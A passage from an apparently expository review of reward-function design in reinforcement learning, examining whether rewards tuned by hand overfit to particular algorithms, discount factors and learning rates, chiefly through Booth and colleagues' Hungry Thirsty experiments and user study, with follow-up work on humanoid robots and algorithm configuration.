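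One obvious source of luck in Hungry Thirsty is where the food and water are placed. Four of the 12 possible layouts are hard ones, with the food and water in opposite corners. If each run draws its layout independently, about one reward in ten will get at most one hard layout in its ten runs, and about one in 13 will get six or more.

Luck also favours some rewards over others. *Let's Play Again* (2019) points out that choosing the highest average often selects the option with the most variable results, not the one with the best expected score. In this task, a reward that does very well in close layouts but fails in distant ones has highly variable results, so it could rank first if the draw happens to include many close layouts.

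Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, observed something similar when searching for rewards for PPO agents in small worlds with keys and doors. One search method, CMA-ES, concentrated its later candidates around earlier successes, and the other drew candidates at random. Each method tried 120 rewards, with three runs on each of two tasks. The three best CMA-ES rewards outscored the three best random ones during the search. In ten new runs per task, all three CMA-ES rewards scored lower than before and below all three random ones. Metoyer suspects that the winners were lucky in the search, but points out that this doesn't explain why all three random ones scored higher in the new runs. The new runs used different random seeds, which may account for part of the change.

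*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the standard remedy, which is to select with a few runs and then evaluate the winner with many new ones. Booth and colleagues did this for the Q-learning rewards. This method gives a fair estimate of the selected reward's score, but it doesn't retest better rewards that scored poorly by chance in the first round.

### Does the best reward change?

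In the first round, a different Q-learning reward came first in each context. Booth and colleagues then retrained the winners and some runners-up 1,000 times each. They compared each context's winner with the three best rewards from another context, and the winner did significantly better in 16 of 18 comparisons.

The two exceptions matter more than you would expect from the count. The table shows the four winners' average scores on retest, again using the midpoints of the published intervals, which extend about 7,600 on either side. The first three columns of scores use a learning rate of 0.05, and the last uses γ = 0.99. A dash means the researchers did not publish a retest.

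| Reward | Came first at | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.5 | Learning rate 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | γ = 0.99 | 98,000 | 107,000 | 101,000 | 54,000 |
| [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5] | γ = 0.8 | 81,000 | 88,000 | – | – |
| [−1, −1, 0, 1] | γ = 0.5 | 60,000 | – | 99,000 | – |
| [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] | learning rate 0.25 | 87,000 | – | – | 77,000 |

The reward in the first row is the task metric, rescaled and shifted. In the first round it scored lower than the published winners at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, but when retested it matched the winner at 0.5 and beat the winner at 0.8 by more than a fifth. So this comparison gives no good evidence that the best reward changes with the discount factor, although some reward that nobody retested could still be better at 0.5 or 0.8.

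Even at γ = 0.99, the order of the top two rewards was uncertain. The runner-up, [−0.05, −0.1, 1.0, 0.5], averaged about 99,000 when retested, marginally more than the winner. But the runner-up does very badly at γ = 0.5, where the optimal behaviour under it is to stay thirsty. A designer working only at γ = 0.99 would have had no reason to prefer the winner, which also works well at other values of γ.

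The ranking did change with the learning rate. At 0.25, the rescaled task metric lost to [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] by 54,000 to 77,000, but at 0.05 it won by 98,000 to 87,000. If D contains these two learning rates in equal shares, the rescaled metric averages 76,000 and the other reward 82,000. By Booth and colleagues' definition, the rescaled metric is therefore overfit to a learning rate of 0.05, even though it states the task faithfully.

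Among the four algorithms, the best reward differed in five of the six pairs. With 107 candidates and ten runs each, luck alone would usually produce different winners, and the researchers did not publish a retest of the winners. PPO and A2C had the same best reward, the plain task metric [0, 0, 1, 1]. This match is harder to attribute to chance, because the probability of a shared winner would be one in 107 if their rankings were unrelated.

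### Eleven versions of the same reward

Many of the rewards in the sweep are the task metric in disguise. Because thirst returns with probability 0.1 after each bite, about one fed step in ten is a thirsty one, and a reward [a, b, c, d] pays on average

e = 0.1c + 0.9d

for a step without hunger. When a and b are equal, every hungry step pays the same amount. The expected return then depends only on when the agent is fed, exactly as with the task metric, apart from scale and a constant. As long as e is greater than a, such a reward has the same optimal behaviour as [0, 0, 1, 1] at every discount factor.

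This applies even to odd-looking rewards. With [−1, −1, 0.5, −0.5], the agent's reward averages −0.4 per step when it is fed and −1 when it is hungry, so it should still eat as much as possible.

Booth and colleagues published 1,000-run retests of 11 rewards of this type, using γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.05. In the table, the relative penalty, −a / (e − a), is the penalty for a hungry step divided by the difference in reward between an average fed step and a hungry one. It measures the constant difference between each reward and the task metric once both are on the same scale.

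| Reward | Relative penalty | Steps without hunger per episode |
|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0, 1] | 0.05 | 47 |
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 0.09 | 49 |
| [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] | 0.41 | 44 |
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0] | 0.50 | 36 |
| [−1, −1, 0.1, 1] | 0.52 | 30 |
| [−1, −1, 0, 1] | 0.53 | 30 |
| [−0.5, −0.5, 0, 0.1] | 0.85 | 11 |
| [−1, −1, 0.1, 0.1] | 0.91 | 9 |
| [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] | 1.01 | 6 |
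| [−0.5, −0.5, −0.1, −0.05] | 1.12 | 4 |
| [−1, −1, 0.5, −0.5] | 1.67 | 3 |

A perfect optimiser would behave identically under all 11 reward functions. The Q-learning agents' scores rank almost exactly in order of the penalty and differ by a factor of nearly 20 from best to worst. Optimistic starting estimates would produce this pattern, since a larger penalty makes untried actions look better for longer. The researchers chose these reward functions for their extreme results, so the 11 are not a fair sample, but this doesn't explain why the scores follow the penalty so closely.

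At lower discount factors, the excess optimism is smaller and disappears faster. The two rewards at the bottom of the table averaged 47 and 48 steps at γ = 0.5, and the two with penalties of 0.85 and 1.01 averaged 48 and 47 at γ = 0.8. So four of the six rewards that Booth and colleagues retested as the most extreme examples of sensitivity to γ were valid throughout. They failed at γ = 0.99 because of how the agent learned.

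The same explanation fits the reversal at the higher learning rate. An agent with a rate of 0.25 loses its optimism about five times as fast as one with a rate of 0.05, so it may benefit from starting with more. The reward that did better at the higher rate has a relative penalty of 0.41, compared with 0.09 for the other. This is only one pair of rewards, and they also differ in how much they vary from bite to bite.

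Large constants also impair learning with neural networks. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested four algorithms, including PPO, on a set of simulated robotics tasks with 100 added to every reward. Almost all combinations of task and algorithm failed catastrophically.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

Examples show that sensitivity exists, but the third hypothesis is about how common it is. Booth and colleagues tested it with Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, which compares two rankings one pair of items at a time. Take any two rewards. If both contexts put the same one ahead, the pair is concordant, and if they disagree, it is discordant. Ignoring ties,

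τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's τ_b, which adjusts for ties. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. A value of 0.12 means that the rankings from the two contexts put about 56% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

| Contexts compared | Rewards | τ_b | Approximate share of pairs in the same order |
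|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
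| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

Booth and colleagues call absolute values below 0.1 uncorrelated and those below 0.2 weakly correlated, and conclude that the hypothesis holds for every comparison except PPO with A2C. The correlations are so low that knowing which of two rewards did better at γ = 0.99 is almost no help in predicting which will do better at γ = 0.5.

The Q-learning rankings are not strictly independent, because with 5,196 rewards even τ = 0.04 is more than four standard errors from zero. The paper gives p = 0.07 for that value, which can't be right for a sample this large. With 107 rewards, unrelated rankings would quite often produce values as far from zero as 0.08, so the four negative values in the table are compatible with no relationship or a weak one in either direction. The 0.13 for PPO and Q-learning is borderline (p = 0.08).

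### What a low correlation can hide

A low τ has several possible causes besides rewards that suit only one learner, and one of them is noise. If two rewards are about equally good, their order is largely random, and each such pair brings τ closer to zero. This matters most when most rewards fail. Suppose that the same tenth of the rewards train a competent agent in every context, and that the order is otherwise random. Only pairs with one good and one bad reward then reliably keep the same order across contexts, and they make up 18% of all pairs. τ would therefore be about 0.18, a weak correlation, even though every reward that worked in one context would work in all the others.

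With A2C, the reward [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10] scored only about 60,000, or 12 steps without hunger per episode, but was still among the nine best, so at least 98 of the 107 rewards did no better. Much of A2C's ranking is therefore an ordering of poor results, and ten runs may not be enough to order them reliably.

A simple check for noise is to rank the rewards twice in the same context, using new runs the second time, and compute τ between the two rankings. If this same-context τ were 0.9, a τ of 0.04 between contexts would be strong evidence of sensitivity, but if it were 0.2, most of the disagreement could be due to chance. Booth and colleagues report no such baseline.

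Designers also care about the top of a ranking far more than the rest of it, and there the algorithms agree better than τ suggests. The appendix highlights the nine best rewards for each of the three neural-network algorithms. PPO and A2C share seven of their nine. PPO and DDQN share four, and A2C and DDQN share three, although τ is slightly negative for both pairs. Unrelated rankings would share fewer than one on average. Three rewards are in all three lists:

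[−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10], [0, 0, 5.5, 10] and [−0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 1]

In all three rewards the first two numbers are equal, so each is the task metric in another form. The first reward also scored about 300,000 with Q-learning. These rewards are evidence against the strong claim that a tuned reward succeeds only with the learner it was tuned on, although 12 steps per episode with A2C is a modest success.

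Disguised task metrics also do well in the Q-learning sweep. They make up at most one in seven of the 5,196 rewards, but they are all nine of the highlighted best rewards at γ = 0.5, six of nine at γ = 0.99 and three of nine at γ = 0.8.

Invalid rewards are another cause of low correlation. The filter removed only one kind of mistake. If the researchers applied it as stated, 756 of the 3,996 remaining rewards (19%) are highest when the agent is both hungry and thirsty. The optimal behaviour under such a reward is never to eat again. A strong learner will learn this and score near zero on the task metric, while a weak one may score higher by eating accidentally. The discount factor can also determine whether a reward is valid, as it does for the runner-up at γ = 0.99. The sweep mixes these cases with valid rewards that are just hard to learn from, so a single τ can't distinguish a change in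 the optimal behaviour from a change in how well the agent learns it.

Analyzing only rewards that are valid in every layout and at every discount factor tested would isolate the effect on learning. The set of 107 rewards comes closer to meeting this condition, but its filter covered only the easy layouts, and [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] passed it.

### One setting per algorithm and one small task

Each algorithm in the second experiment had one fixed set of hyperparameters. The learning rate, for instance, was 0.001 for A2C and DDQN and 0.005 for PPO. A reward that failed with A2C might have worked at another learning rate. The experiment therefore compares four combinations of algorithm and settings, and can't show how much of a difference between two of them comes from the algorithm.

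Tuning each algorithm first would be fairer, but it can again select settings that scored well by luck. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023), settings chosen for Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-link arm, performed more than four times worse on new random seeds than on the seeds used for tuning.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full sweep. Muslimani and colleagues came closest when they scored 17 Hungry Thirsty rewards, taken or adapted from the 2023 data, for a study of how people choose between rewards. They used the 4 × 4 grid and three tabular algorithms: Q-learning and its close relatives SARSA and Expected SARSA. They ran each algorithm with 18 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, for 10,000 episodes at γ = 0.99, with ten seeds.

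The two rewards with the best averages across all these learners were again rescaled task metrics. [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10] reached about 52 steps without hunger per episode by the end of training, and [0, 0, 10, 10] about 50. The other ten rewards that gave a zero or negative value for being hungry but not thirsty averaged between 30 and 44 steps. The five that gave a positive value averaged between 1.1 and 1.6.

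At least one of those five reward functions failed even though it made the right behaviour optimal. Under [−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1], even when food and water are nine steps apart, the farthest possible on this grid, travelling between them is worth about 27 at γ = 0.99. Staying at the water is worth at most 20, so a perfect optimiser would go and eat. The tabular learners averaged 1.6 steps without hunger, which suggests that they nearly always settled at the water.

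This failure was consistent across dozens of learners, so one unlucky setting is unlikely to explain it. But it doesn't extend to every algorithm. Another of the five rewards, [−0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 1], had an average of 1.2. The reward that ranked first with DDQN differs from it only in having −0.1 instead of −0.2, and DDQN averaged between 28 and 46 steps with that reward, on a larger and harder grid.

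Muslimani and colleagues published averages over all three algorithms, not a ranking for each, so their results can't confirm or refute the low correlations. The standard deviations were large, between 34 and 44 steps for the 12 better rewards, so the same reward often succeeded in some runs and failed in others. The averages don't show how much of this variation came from the algorithm, its settings, the layout or luck.

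## What did expert practitioners do in the controlled study?

Booth and colleagues watched 30 people design rewards for Hungry Thirsty to find out whether people who tune rewards by hand end up choosing ones that depend on the learner. The computational experiments don't show this. The 107 rewards in the comparison of algorithms came from these 30 people.

### An hour with a notebook

The participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates from four US research universities. To count as an expert, a participant had to have done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each received $40 for a one-hour session.

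The practitioners worked in a Jupyter notebook, a web page that mixes text with runnable code. It explained the rules and showed an animation of an agent, and participants then chose a reward, an algorithm and hyperparameters. Some chose the reward first and others the algorithm, so that the order wouldn't push everyone towards tuning the reward. Each of the four reward numbers could be anything from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Participants could apparently also multiply the whole reward by a scaling factor, since two of them talked about choosing one and some rewards contain numbers as large as 100.

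While an agent trained, the notebook showed a graph of the task metric for each episode, a graph of the return under the participant's own reward, and a heatmap of where the agent was spending its time on the grid. If the return rises while the metric stays flat, the agent is learning something the designer didn't want. Afterwards, participants could watch any trained agent for one episode or look up the graphs and settings of earlier runs.

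Participants said what they were thinking as they worked, and the experimenter took notes. They had to train at least three agents, though they could train the same one three times. After 55 minutes, they submitted the best configuration they had tried. The researchers promised to train an agent with each submission and pay an extra $10 to the ten participants whose agents scored highest. The first 12 participants struggled with the 6 × 6 grid, so the other 18 used the 4 × 4 grid.

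An hour is short for this kind of work. On the researchers' machine, training for 5,000 episodes took about three minutes with DDQN, seven with PPO and eight and a half with A2C. Someone who spent 55 minutes only on training could finish 17 runs with DDQN, seven with PPO or six with A2C, although participants could stop a run early. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), practitioners could check a reward without training an agent, and they adjusted it 44 to 50 times on average.

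### Two measures of overfitting

Twenty-eight of the 30 participants tried more than one reward. For every reward that a participant had tried, Booth and colleagues trained ten agents with each of DDQN, PPO and A2C, using the same fixed settings as in their comparison of algorithms. They counted a participant's final reward as overfit if another reward that the same person had tried scored over 20,000 higher with at least one of the three algorithms. Over 5,000 episodes, a gap of 20,000 is a difference of four steps without hunger per episode.

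They applied this test to the 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final reward was valid at least in the easiest layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had overfit.

The appendix gives a stricter measure, which compares a reward's average score over all three algorithms. By this measure, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfit. An average can't be 20,000 higher unless the score with at least one algorithm is too, so these 11 should all be among the 15. The 24 also seem to include the two people who tried only one reward and therefore couldn't overfit at all. Without them, the share is 11 of 22, or half. (The validity results below imply that 25 final rewards were valid in the easiest layouts, so one of the counts is off by one.)

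The average is closer to the formal definition. Participant P28, for example, submitted [−1, −0.05, −0.25, 1], which averaged 8,793, or fewer than two steps without hunger per episode. P28 had also tried and rejected [−1, −0.1, 0, 1], which was clearly better, though still not good, averaging 35,367, or about seven such steps per episode.

### Participant P20

In the paper's main example of overfitting, participant P20 tried the reward [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, or about 28 steps without hunger per episode. P20 then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031 with DDQN, or one step without hunger every five episodes.

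These rewards look very different, but they are nearly the same. Dividing the final reward by 100 gives

[−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1]

and adding 0.05 to every number in the rejected reward gives

[−0.05, 0.15, −0.05, 1.05]

Neither change affects which behaviour is optimal in this task. The largest remaining difference is in the third number, which applies to only about one fed step in ten. In effect, P20 multiplied the reward by about 100 and otherwise barely changed it.

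The scale is therefore the most likely reason for the collapse with DDQN. This would fit Lee and colleagues' estimate of how strongly scale affects training a value network. Other participants also considered scale. P25 had heard that it was "pretty important", and P27 reasoned that the factor should be very large because the agent would rarely find food.

P20's final reward probably didn't fail with every algorithm. The appendix lists it among the nine rewards whose scores differed most between PPO and A2C, so it must have worked noticeably better with one of them. The reward does depend on the learner, but the dependence seems to come from a single multiplier. Dividing the reward by 100 might have made it work with DDQN, although nobody has reported trying this.

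### Bad luck, bad choices and overfitting

P20's gap of 137,000 is nearly seven times the threshold. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret because each participant has many chances to fail under the 68% measure. With an average of 4.1 rewards per participant, the final reward has about three alternatives. Testing them with three algorithms makes about nine comparisons, and losing any one of these counts as a failure.

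Suppose that all of a participant's rewards are equally good, and that each alternative has a 12% chance of coming out more than 20,000 ahead by luck. If the nine comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one such result is

1 − 0.88⁹ ≈ 68%

which happens to be the share that the study found. It doesn't take much noise to produce a 12% chance. With ten runs per average, a standard deviation between runs of about eight steps per episode is enough. The actual noise may well be larger. When Booth and colleagues retested a reward with DDQN, its average fell by 93,000, more than four times the threshold.

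The real comparisons are not independent, because they all involve the same final reward, and most A2C scores were so low that large gaps must have been rare. So luck alone would probably produce a figure below 68%. It's hard to say how far below, because the researchers didn't publish the spread between runs.

The study also tests only half of the formal definition of overfitting, and more runs wouldn't fix this. It checks whether a participant's final reward does worse than an alternative with standard learners, but not whether it did better with the participant's own learner. Participants could change the reward, algorithm and settings all at once, so the researchers tested the rewards with standard learners instead of each person's own. If P28's rejected reward would also have done better with P28's own learner, then P28 made a poor choice but didn't overfit.

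Poor choices alone could easily account for a figure like 68%. A participant who tries four rewards of clearly different quality and submits one at random has a 75% chance of submitting a reward that isn't the best. That participant would then count as having overfit, even if all three algorithms ranked the four rewards identically. Booth and colleagues released their data, so someone could still train each participant's rewards with the learner that the participant submitted and see which reward performs best.

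Participants also had little information for choosing a reward. The notebook drew a new layout for every agent, and a third of the layouts are hard. Someone who trained one agent on each of two rewards therefore had a 44% chance of getting a hard layout for one and an easier layout for the other. A careful participant could have noticed this from the heatmap, but the graph of the task metric would have mixed the effect of the reward with that of the layout.

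The bonus also gave participants no incentive to write a portable reward. It depended on the score of an agent trained with the participant's own reward, algorithm and settings, and the score covered all of training, so faster learning raised it. A participant could have earned the bonus with a reward that worked only with DDQN at one learning rate. Many real projects have the same incentive, so this doesn't make the study unrealistic, but the results can't show how people design rewards when they know that others will reuse them.

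In her doctoral thesis, *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment*, Booth (2024) concludes from this work that the reward functions experts write depend on the learning algorithm. This seems likely for anyone who tunes the two together. But the 68% and 46% figures show only that many participants submitted a reward function after trying another that did better with some standard learning algorithm.

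### Tuning the reward during training

*LiveTune*, a follow-up by Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Sheybani and colleagues (2024), gives a hint about how well the participants' own agents did. Their program lets a user change the reward and hyperparameters while an agent is still training. Seven people used it on the 4 × 4 version of Hungry Thirsty. Three of them met the 2023 study's definition of an expert, and the other four got a short tutorial first. All seven watched a live graph of the task metric and a live heatmap as they adjusted the values.

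The experts took 35 minutes on average, and their agents averaged 86.51 steps without hunger per episode. The paper reports an average of 5.08 steps for DDQN agents in the 2023 data. If that figure describes the agents participants submitted, many people who chose DDQN never found a reward that worked even with DDQN, so it would be odd to say they had overfit their rewards to it.

The comparison is weak evidence, though. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to work with or without the program, and they don't say whether both averages cover the same part of training. The 2023 participants used two grids, and 12 of the 30 had the harder one. The paper's abstract reports a fivefold improvement, but the two averages differ by a factor of 17. The higher average is also surprisingly high. By a rough calculation, perfect behaviour on the 4 × 4 grid would average about 85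 steps over random layouts, so either all seven people trained nearly perfect agents or several had easy layouts.

Live tuning may also make a reward more dependent on its context, because the agent keeps what it learned under the earlier version when the user changes the reward partway through training. A new agent trained with only the final four numbers might therefore turn out very differently.

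### Rewards that ask for the wrong behaviour

The study's results on validity are more reliable than those on overfitting because they don't depend on a noisy learner. Booth and colleagues used value iteration, which computes nearly optimal behaviour directly from the known rules of the environment. For each layout, they computed one policy from the participant's reward and discount factor, and another from the sparse reward at γ = 0.99. They ran both policies for 100 episodes and counted the participant's reward as valid in that layout if both earned the same score on the task metric.

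| Grid | Valid with food and water in adjacent corners | Valid with food and water in opposite corners |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| 4 × 4 | 15 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Both | 25 of 30 (83%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

More than half of the participants therefore submitted a reward that made the wrong behaviour optimal in at least some layouts, so a better algorithm wouldn't have helped there.

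For example, under participant P23's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking receives up to 0.5 per step. On the 4 × 4 grid, going back and forth between water and food yields about 0.62 per step when they are three steps apart, so the agent should go and eat. When they are nine steps apart, it yields only about 0.39, so the optimal behaviour is to stay at the water.

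P23 might never have seen this happen. A person who trained four agents had about a 20% chance of never getting a layout with food and water in opposite corners. Participants were told in the notebook that the corners were random, and the researchers wanted a reward that worked in all of them, but the interface had no tool for testing a reward systematically across layouts.

### Scoring situations one at a time

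To find out why people wrote invalid rewards, Booth and colleagues analysed the sessions thematically. They summarised each statement in a short code, which gave 990 codes, then grouped these into 212 detailed themes and then ten broad ones. Participants relied on folklore, intuition, trial and error, hypotheses, random guesses and reasoning, and often switched between them. Sixteen of the 30 pointed out a specific error at least once before they changed the reward.

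Twenty-five participants (83%) used the reward to score how good each situation was. P25 described this most clearly, saying that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be only hungry than only thirsty. P25's reward was 1 for neither, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty, and −1 for both.

As a ranking of situations, this is reasonable. An agent that isn't thirsty can at least go and eat, while a thirsty agent has to walk to the water first. But the agent's total reward depends on how long it spends in each situation. Suppose that food and water are nine steps apart and that the agent makes a successful trip. Ignoring discounting, it can expect roughly this:

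| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eating until thirst returns | 10 | 9 × 1 − 0.35 = 8.65 |
| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × (−1) = −9 |
| Drinking | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 29 | 2.65 |

If the agent stays at the water and drinks for the same 29 steps, it receives up to 8.7. Staying would be better even if every trip succeeded, and only about 39% do. The optimal behaviour is to drink for ever. When food and water are only three steps apart, the two options are worth about the same.

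P25 gave −1 to being hungry and thirsty because it is the worst situation. But the agent has to pass through that situation after every meal, and the penalties it receives at each step cancel out the whole reward for eating. P5 noticed this problem during the session and remarked that the penalty was too large because the agent would incur it on the way back to the water.

Only nine participants (30%) mentioned how rewards accumulate or how often the agent visits each situation. Since 25 scored situations one by one, at least four did both. P23, who discussed accumulation, explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet P23's own reward function gives 0.5 for that situation. So a designer who knows about the problem still has to work out the total rewards for each layout, or find a tool that does.

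These percentages count only what participants said aloud. Some may have thought about accumulation without mentioning it, so the 30% is a minimum. Still, Booth and colleagues identify inattention to accumulation as the main cause of invalid rewards, and note that Knox and Stone (2015) found the same short-sighted pattern when non-experts trained agents by giving feedback.

Twenty-nine of the 30 participants (97%) shaped their rewards, although all the available algorithms could learn from the sparse one. In the comparison of algorithms, the sparse reward came first with both PPO and A2C, so most people who used those two would have done well to keep it. With DDQN, it wasn't among the nine best. Participants hoping for the bonus therefore had a reason to try shaping, but few had time to find out whether it helped. Reading a reward's numbers isn't a reliable substitute for testing it, either.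 When Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards based on the 2023 data, 55% did no better than chance if they saw only the rewards.

### Non-experts, goals and rewards

Experts might do badly with rewards because rewards are an unnatural way to say what one wants. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested a version of this idea with people recruited online, most of whom had never taken an AI course. Fifteen participants watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car picking up a passenger. They tried to specify the behaviour in each video both as a goal, by listing the facts that should be true at the end, and as a reward, by filling in a table of points for taking certain actions while certain facts were true.

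Of the 45 rewards, 21 were correct, compared with 8 of the 45 goals, although the researchers had expected goals to be easier to get right. Many people wrote goals that included facts true only partway through the task, such as the robot holding the suitcase, which it puts down before the end. Such a goal specifies the wrong final state, whereas a reward can include points for intermediate steps and still produce the right behaviour.

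The advantage disappeared in two follow-ups. When new videos marked the facts that became false along the way, five participants got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards right. In a simpler version of the suitcase task, where people gave points for facts alone, 15 participants got 10 goals and 10 rewards right. People did find rewards harder to write. In the main study, they took about 149 seconds on average to write a reward and 82 to write a goal, and most said goals were easier.

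Like the experts, these participants often gave points for more things than necessary, doing so in 16 of the 21 correct reward functions. People seem to reward steps toward the goal as well as the goal itself, whether or not they know how reinforcement learning works.

These results do not show that non-experts design rewards as well as the experts in the 2023 study. Rani and colleagues also used value iteration to check rewards, so no reward had to work with an actual learning algorithm. Each reward had to reproduce only one behaviour, which the participant had just watched, from one starting point. The tasks had no randomness, and agents couldn't get stuck in loops. Participants therefore couldn't make the same mistake as P25 and P23, whose reward functions made it worthwhile for an agent to collect small rewards at the water indefinitely.

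## Does the same dependence appear in larger tasks and automated reward search?

Few researchers have tested directly for this dependence in larger tasks or automated reward search. A direct test needs at least two rewards and two algorithms, with every algorithm trained on every reward. Training several algorithms on one reward shows only that some did better, perhaps because they are better algorithms. Tuning a separate reward for each algorithm doesn't show whether each reward would have worked just as well with the other algorithms. Most of the evidence from robotics and automated search has one of these gaps, although a few studies test enough combinations to be useful.

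### Swapping rewards between learners on a walking robot

In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) made the swap in both directions. FastTD3 is a fast version of TD3. Like PPO, TD3 trains an actor and a critic, but it stores and reuses its experience instead of discarding it after each update. TD3's actor also picks one definite action, to which the program adds noise for exploration.

The researchers trained a simulated G1 humanoid robot to walk. A reward tuned for PPO produced a natural gait with PPO, but with FastTD3 it produced abrupt arm movements that made the gait unusable on a real robot. The researchers then strengthened the penalty terms until FastTD3 produced a smooth walk, and trained PPO on the new reward. PPO learned slowly, and the robot walked too slowly to be useful.

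The strong claim predicts this pattern, and the task is realistic. But the evidence covers only one robot and one skill, and the researchers compared the gaits by eye without publishing scores for the swap. The robot also walked in all four combinations, so "fail" here means that the gait wasn't good enough for an engineer to put on hardware.

The abrupt arm movements may also be a result of successful learning, because a learner that gets closer to the maximum of a reward is more likely to exploit whatever the reward leaves out. If the reward tuned with PPO hardly penalised jerky arm movements, they may have been close to optimal, and PPO's policy may have looked natural only because PPO never found them. A stronger learner would then have exposed a fault the reward already had. Seo and colleagues' remark that return may not capture how useful a policy is in practice fits this explanation,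 but they didn't test it.

Two other humanoid studies changed the learning algorithm but kept the reward fixed. In one, *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026), simulated runners trained with TD3 or SAC (which maximises reward and entropy together) covered about 100 metres in 10 seconds, while those trained with PPO covered about 60 metres with shorter strides. The project used FastTD3 by default, so its designers probably shaped the reward around that algorithm, but nobody tuned a reward for PPO to test this.

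*LocoMuJoCo* (2026) reports a milder case, with the algorithms in the opposite order. Its agents learned to imitate 13 recorded movements on another humanoid, with five runs per movement and algorithm. PPO reached a return of about 1,530, SAC 1,260 and TD3 1,080. All three kept the robot going for roughly 900 to 925 of a possible 1,000 steps, so the reward worked tolerably well with each. PPO came last in the sprint and first here, so neither result can be explained by PPO being the weaker or stronger algorithm in general.

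### Three rewards and five discount factors

The closest match to Booth and colleagues' discount-factor experiment comes from a different field. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained agents to adjust a setting of another program while it ran.

The program was a genetic algorithm solving OneMax, in which it must find a hidden string of n bits. After each guess, it receives the number of correct bits. At every step the agent chooses the population size, which is the number of guesses the program makes before it keeps the best one. The task metric is the total number of guesses needed to find the string. Theorists have already worked out good policies for this problem, which the researchers can use for comparison.

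They tried three rewards with DDQN:

- The plain reward is the number of newly correct bits minus the number of guesses made in that step.
- The scaled reward is the plain reward divided by n.
- The shifted reward is the plain reward minus a constant, which a formula sets from the rewards seen in early random play.

They trained ten agents for each combination of reward, discount factor and string length. The table shows the average number of guesses per bit needed by the best policy found for 100-bit strings.

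| Reward | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995 | γ = 0.9998 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.71 | 6.44 | 5.86 | 5.51 | 5.50 |
| Scaled | 6.71 | 5.84 | 5.76 | 5.40 | 5.40 |
| Shifted | 6.72 | 5.44 | 5.53 | 5.61 | 5.63 |

A near-optimal policy needs 5.31 guesses per bit, and the theorists' policy, limited to the population sizes available to the agent, needs 5.93.

The shifted reward is the best of the three at γ = 0.99 and the worst at 0.9998 and 1. The same is true for strings of 50, 200 and 300 bits, so this reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. The shifted reward needs about 15% fewer guesses than the plain one at γ = 0.99, but only about 2% more at γ = 1.

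These figures overstate how well every reward performs, because the researchers saved a policy every 2,000 steps and reported the best. The reversal is much larger when performance is measured over the whole of training. On this measure, where lower is again better, the shifted reward goes from 0.34 at γ = 0.99 to 4.26 at γ = 1, and the plain reward goes from 4.32 to 0.99. Matching the reward to the discount factor would matter a great deal to someone who had to stop training at an arbitrary point.

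### Why the shift helps at one discount factor and hurts at another

Nguyen and colleagues took the reward shift from Sun and colleagues' work on optimistic value estimates, and they attribute its benefit to better exploration. They found that agents with the shifted reward changed their policies more during training, which supports this explanation. But they say their observations may not fully explain why the shift conflicts with high discount factors.

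A change in the optimal behaviour could account for part of it. Episodes end when the program finds the string, so subtracting a constant from every reward penalises each step the program takes, which can change the behaviour that is optimal.

Suppose one bit is still wrong. These figures are invented. A small population makes 2 guesses per step and has a 1 in 100 chance of finishing, so it needs 200 guesses on average. A large population makes 20 guesses per step and has a 1 in 6 chance, so it needs 120. The task metric favours the large population. If each step costs c and ends the episode with probability p, the expected discounted cost is

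c / (1 − γ(1 − p))

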